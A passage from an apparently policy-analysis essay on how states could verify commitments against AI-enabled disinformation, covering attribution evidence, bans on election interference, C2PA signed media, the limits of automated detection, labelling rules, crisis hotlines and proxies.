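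The match between the private record and the public posts is much stronger evidence than either would be alone. It also depended on luck, since the operators had gone ahead without ChatGPT and OpenAI learned of the campaign only because one of them wanted help with paperwork. Hardly anyone saw the campaign. On one YouTube channel that used the hashtag, no video had more than four views. An agreement that required proof of harm would not have covered the campaign, but a rule against impersonating foreign residents could have.

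Operators also give themselves away through language. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, supposedly a community of experts in Israel. The institute's website referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans called that government the traffic-light coalition, after its parties' colours, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several related languages. A German or English writer is unlikely to have chosen the word. OpenAI also found that 34 of the 36 institute articles it checked were copies of work published elsewhere.

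OpenAI concluded that the accounts very likely came from Russia. It did not name a government agency, and it could not determine how the operators were connected to a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute. Enforcing a rule between states would require linking the accounts to a government. In another case, OpenAI found an account from one suspected Chinese operation posting the same images as accounts from another, but judged this not enough to prove the two operations were linked.

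### What a government can show without exposing its sources

A government can publish evidence that anyone could have found, even when it must keep its spies' messages secret. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, did this in a report on 77 Storm-1516 operations. The report, marked for unrestricted circulation, describes Storm-1516's stories and how they spread. Russian diplomats can dispute each claim in such a report, and journalists in other countries can check who is right.

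Secret evidence is much less persuasive to outsiders. In *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on a press round table where Mark Warner and Jim Himes, members of the congressional intelligence committees, described Russian and Chinese efforts. The public got the lawmakers' conclusions without the underlying intelligence. An ally might accept those conclusions, but Moscow can deny them.

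Analysts can still use intelligence indirectly, to choose which accounts to examine for open evidence they can publish. The Active Measures Working Group relied on unclassified and declassified evidence in the 1980s for the same reason. But publishing evidence also helps operators avoid detection. Now that OpenAI has explained the *svetofor* mistake, competent operators will check their own work for similar ones.

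Investigators also depend on what platforms let them see. Of the content EEAS recorded in 2025, 88% was on X, partly because researchers can get data from X more easily than from most other large platforms, which restrict access. Anyone checking an agreement from outside would therefore know far more about X than about TikTok or Facebook.

### Voting systems and false orders

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*, James Lindsay distinguishes foreign influence on what voters think from interference with voting or the count. His examples of interference include bomb threats to polling places, ransomware that locks voting data, and hacking that changes who may vote or how officials count votes.

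A ban on election interference does well on most of the tests. Officials can compare a machine count with paper ballots, and intruders often leave traces in network logs. Breaking into a voter database would violate the ban even if the intruder changed nothing. Because the ban concerns how elections are run, it would not restrict political argument.

The UN norm on critical infrastructure already covers part of this, but only for acts that break international law. A new commitment could drop that condition. Rivals would give up little by accepting it because, according to Lindsay, this sort of interference, unlike influence, has little history in the United States. That also limits what the commitment would achieve, and it would not have covered the Talarico video.

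A rule against tampering would need a careful definition, which should make clear that buying a public voter list is not a breach. In July 2026 President Trump warned that American election systems were vulnerable and accused China of trying to influence the 2020 election. According to Lindsay, the conduct Trump cited was the legal acquisition of voter rolls.

A promise not to fake another country's leaders or commanders would address a rarer but more dangerous act. Both sides have a strong reason to agree, since any leader can be the victim and no nuclear power wants its rival's officers to act on a forged order. The weak point is attribution, because the person in the fake can expose it within minutes but finding its maker may take weeks. Negotiators could protect parody by limiting the promise to government agents who present a fake as genuine.

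Banning such fakes only "in a crisis" would create another threshold, because the two sides would argue about when the crisis had begun. A ban at all times except during armed conflict would be simpler. Governments would probably insist on that exception, since the law of war has long allowed armies to send bogus orders in an enemy commander's name. Armed conflict is also a threshold, but governments usually find it easier to recognise than a crisis.

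### How a signature works

Exposing a forged order is easier if people can recognise a real one, and digital signatures make that possible. A leading standard for media is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of projects by Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. C2PA describes a process that works roughly as follows:

1. Software runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single pixel produces a different string.
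2. The software puts the hash into a record called a manifest, along with statements about the file, such as when somebody made it and whether they used AI.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a long secret number that only the signer should hold.
4. A viewer's software uses the matching public key to check the signature. It also recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest.
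5. Finally, it checks whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

If a file passes C2PA's checks, the viewer knows that the holder of the key signed it and that nobody has altered the protected content since. C2PA is not meant to show that the content is true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) warns that an attacker can strip off one manifest and attach another with different statements. This would not work on a ministry's video if viewers accepted only manifests signed with the ministry's own key.

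According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), another gap is that C2PA's check for changes skips certain parts of a file, and some advocates have promised more than the standard delivers. A foreign ministry could avoid the gap by signing the entire file.

Two governments could agree to give their public keys to each other's embassies in person and to digitally sign every official statement on military matters. Each could check the other's compliance at any time by downloading a statement and verifying its signature. No agency would have to reveal a source, and private speech would not be affected, because the duty would apply only to a government's own statements. In *Beyond Accusation* (2026), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University makes a related proposal that US and Chinese provenance standards be compatible, so that a label attached to an AI-made image in one country remains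 readable in the other.

Signatures create two new risks. Someone who stole the signing key could sign a false order, which people would be more likely to believe. And a government could disown a genuine but embarrassing recording because it carried no signature.

### What happens when the metadata is gone

Most copies of a signed video soon lose their credentials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the manifest. It treats a manifest as evidence of provenance, but a missing manifest as no evidence either way.

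This loss matters less for genuine official messages than for fakes. If a ministry's video loses its signature, a viewer can find the original on the ministry's website, but an AI-generated video that loses its label looks like any other video and has no original to consult. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that to deter people from removing labels, platforms would have to treat every unlabelled file as suspicious, so people who took ordinary photographs would need credentials too. Dissidents who have to stay anonymous would have particular reason to object.

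C2PA's remedy for lost manifests is a "durable" credential. The software hides a watermark in the picture or sound, or stores a fingerprint of the content, and a platform can use either to find the manifest in online storage. Watermarks survive more editing than metadata does, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026). But a skilled attacker may be able to move a watermark from one file to another, and anybody can paste the Content Credentials logo onto a picture.

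Platforms also fail to label much of the AI-generated content they have promised to label. In a March 2026 audit, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Most platforms had improved since Indicator's first audit in October 2025, when the five together correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts. Indicator did not try to avoid labels, as an operator for Storm-1516 would.

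### A million posts and one message

A government might instead use software to search for hidden operations, but the software's results can't be the basis for accusing another state. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a platform carries a million posts and 1 in 1,000 comes from a state-run account. A detector that catches 95% of the state-run posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 10,940 posts, of which only 950, or about 9%, would be state-run.

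| | Posts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| State-run | 1,000 | 950 |
| Everyone else's | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are right, or about 9%. Honest posts are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces about ten false alarms for every true one. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave about half the flags wrong. Checking all 10,940 flags by hand, at an hour each, would take one person about six years. Reviewers would then have to find out which state was behind each of the 950 true ones.

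Suppose a defence ministry publishes one signed video, and 500 altered copies circulate. When viewers check these files against the ministry's public key, the original passes and all 500 altered copies fail. The check would be just as reliable with five million altered copies, because each viewer is testing a single file and doesn't need to find the others. An altered copy has practically no chance of passing as long as the ministry's private key stays secret and nobody breaks the signature scheme.

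A failed check is less informative. If X re-encodes the genuine video, that copy also fails, so a failure leaves a file unconfirmed but doesn't prove it is fake.

### Labels, complaints and shared logs

Sophie Kent, a cadet at the US Air Force Academy, proposes a Synthetic Media Disclosure Agreement in Modern Diplomacy's *Countering AI-Driven Disinformation*. States would require a standard label on all AI-made or AI-altered media meant for the public and pass laws to punish influential people, including officials and contractors, who spread unlabelled material. Other states could use diplomatic pressure, sanctions or tariffs against a government that refused to adopt such laws.

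Kent's rule does not depend on harm, which is an advantage over an attack trigger. But it regulates the use of AI rather than deception, so a newspaper that used AI to sharpen a photograph might need a label, while a government could hire an actor to repeat the lie about Talarico without breaking the rule. The proposal also relies on governments to prosecute their own personnel, and Moscow is unlikely to punish intelligence officers for following orders.

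Requiring a label that names the government that paid for a story would fit the problem better. The rule would have covered the stories that the US military secretly placed in Iraqi newspapers after 2003, even though people wrote them. Once a payment came to light, the only question would be whether the story had a label, not whether it was true. But payments rarely come to light, and the sponsor of a covert campaign wants to hide what the label would reveal. Rivals might sign the commitment for appearances and label only outlets whose ownership is already well known, such as CGTN.

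A complaint channel is easier to check. If a government promises to answer within six hours, time stamps show whether it did. Dong suggests adding a similar arrangement to existing US-China crisis communications, so that both governments have a few hours to verify a suspicious video before either responds politically, though Dong does not expect them to agree on the truth. During the Cuban missile crisis, Dong notes, one important message from Nikita Khrushchev took close to twelve hours to receive and decode.

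The proposal fits the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September, though neither government has said the channel covers disinformation. Like any hotline, it would help most with fakes made by a third party, since the sponsor of a covert campaign could answer on time and still deny involvement.

Dong also asks each government to publish more of its official records in a form that AI models can read. This could reduce the data voids that let chatbots repeat a new lie, though it would also give the models each government's own version of events.

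Shared evidence from AI companies would do more to expose offenders. OpenAI already publishes some of what it finds, and an agreement could require companies to keep relevant records and show them to approved investigators, though outsiders would still struggle to tell what a company had left out. This could work among allies with independent courts, but it would be dangerous between the United States and China, because some of the officials requesting records might be running the operations. OpenAI's account of the Chinese campaigns includes a claim that operators forged US county court documents to get a platform to remove content. The same people could misuse formal record requests to identify dissidents.

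A general ban on disinformation would have all these problems. Investigators would have to judge whether each statement was false, whether its author knew, and often whether it did enough harm to count as a violation. Like the content rules that Russia and China proposed at the UN, the ban would also cover legitimate speech.

### Would democracies be the only ones to comply?

Morgan Plummer, a former senior Pentagon official, argues that some limits are worth adopting even if other countries do not, though many American officials would object that the United States would keep such promises while Russia and China evaded them. Plummer's *Operating AI in the Gray Zone* (2025) classifies uses of AI as prohibited, restricted or permitted. The prohibited uses include large-scale deception with deepfakes and synthetic personas, and AI-enabled interference in another state's democratic processes.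 Plummer wants the president to order the National Security Council to write the framework, and Congress to put it into law.

Plummer's main reason for restraint is self-interest, since covert deception damages American credibility and invites others to respond in kind. The evidence on persuasion also supports restraint, though Plummer doesn't use it. If exposed campaigns have seldom changed many minds, the United States would lose little by ruling out operations like the Pentagon's campaign against Chinese vaccines.

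The framework is less clear about detecting disinformation, which Plummer lists under both restricted and permitted uses, so an official would not know whether it needed special oversight. A unilateral limit is also hard for foreigners to verify because they can't see American orders. Congress could check compliance in secret, but Beijing would have little reason to trust its findings.

A better objection to restraint concerns countries that block foreign news, where an openly American broadcaster may not reach anyone. A rule could let a government hide how its message gets past the censors, as long as it doesn't lie about who is speaking.

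Signed messages largely avoid the problem of unequal compliance. If Russia refused to sign its statements, an American signature would still help a Russian officer recognise a genuine American message.

### What proxies change

Proxies make prohibitions much harder to enforce. In EEAS's sample of the most active channels, 4.5% had undisclosed links to a state and 86% were "state-aligned". A government can move work from the first group to the second by adding a contractor.

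Sanctions reduce the benefit of this method, because the EU can punish a contractor without proving that the Kremlin ordered each post. Its governments decide unanimously, based on intelligence and a diplomatic assessment, and don't need a criminal conviction. The EU has listed about 150 people and organisations for information manipulation under its sanctions over Ukraine, and more than 50 under a newer regime for Russia's destabilising activities. The Social Design Agency is among them. A listing can freeze a contractor's assets and stop European firms from serving it.

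But sanctions on a contractor don't prove that a state broke its commitment. An agreement would need broad language on responsibility, like Litvinov's 1933 promise to restrain any organisation that took Soviet money. Such language would make a government responsible for its contractors even when it hadn't approved a particular video, so a government that relies on contractors would probably reject it.

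### Who would do the checking?

After 2016 the US government created several offices to deal with foreign influence. Lawfare dates the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force to 2017, the cybersecurity agency CISA to 2018 and the Foreign Malign Influence Center to December 2019. The Trump administration closed or cut back much of this work in 2025.

CBS News reported that Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI task force on 5 February, her first day in office. Her order said this would end "risks of further weaponization and abuses of prosecutorial discretion", according to Michigan Public (2025). She also reduced enforcement of the law on foreign agents. CISA put staff who worked on foreign disinformation on leave, along with ten regional election security advisers. In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation. ASIS International reports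 that Secretary of State Marco Rubio presented the closure as a return to free speech principles at home. The administration also gutted the Foreign Malign Influence Center, although Just Security notes that by law it can't formally close the center until 2028.

The free speech argument has some merit. In the detector example, 9,990 of the flagged posts came from people with no connection to a foreign state, so an office that acted on every flag would mostly trouble ordinary citizens. Just Security replies that the center never recommended censoring anyone. But the argument doesn't explain the loss of election security advisers, whose field doesn't require officials to judge what voters say.

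*Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said federal cooperation with the states and industry had weakened before the midterms. Private companies did some of the investigating instead, as Graphika did with the Talarico video. A company can inform the public, but it can't file a formal complaint under a treaty or impose sanctions.

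Of the commitments considered here, signed messages would suffer least from these cuts because a foreign ministry needs only a few technicians to check them. Verifying a ban on interference with voting systems would require people who can examine a county's computers after a break-in and a government willing to publish what they find.
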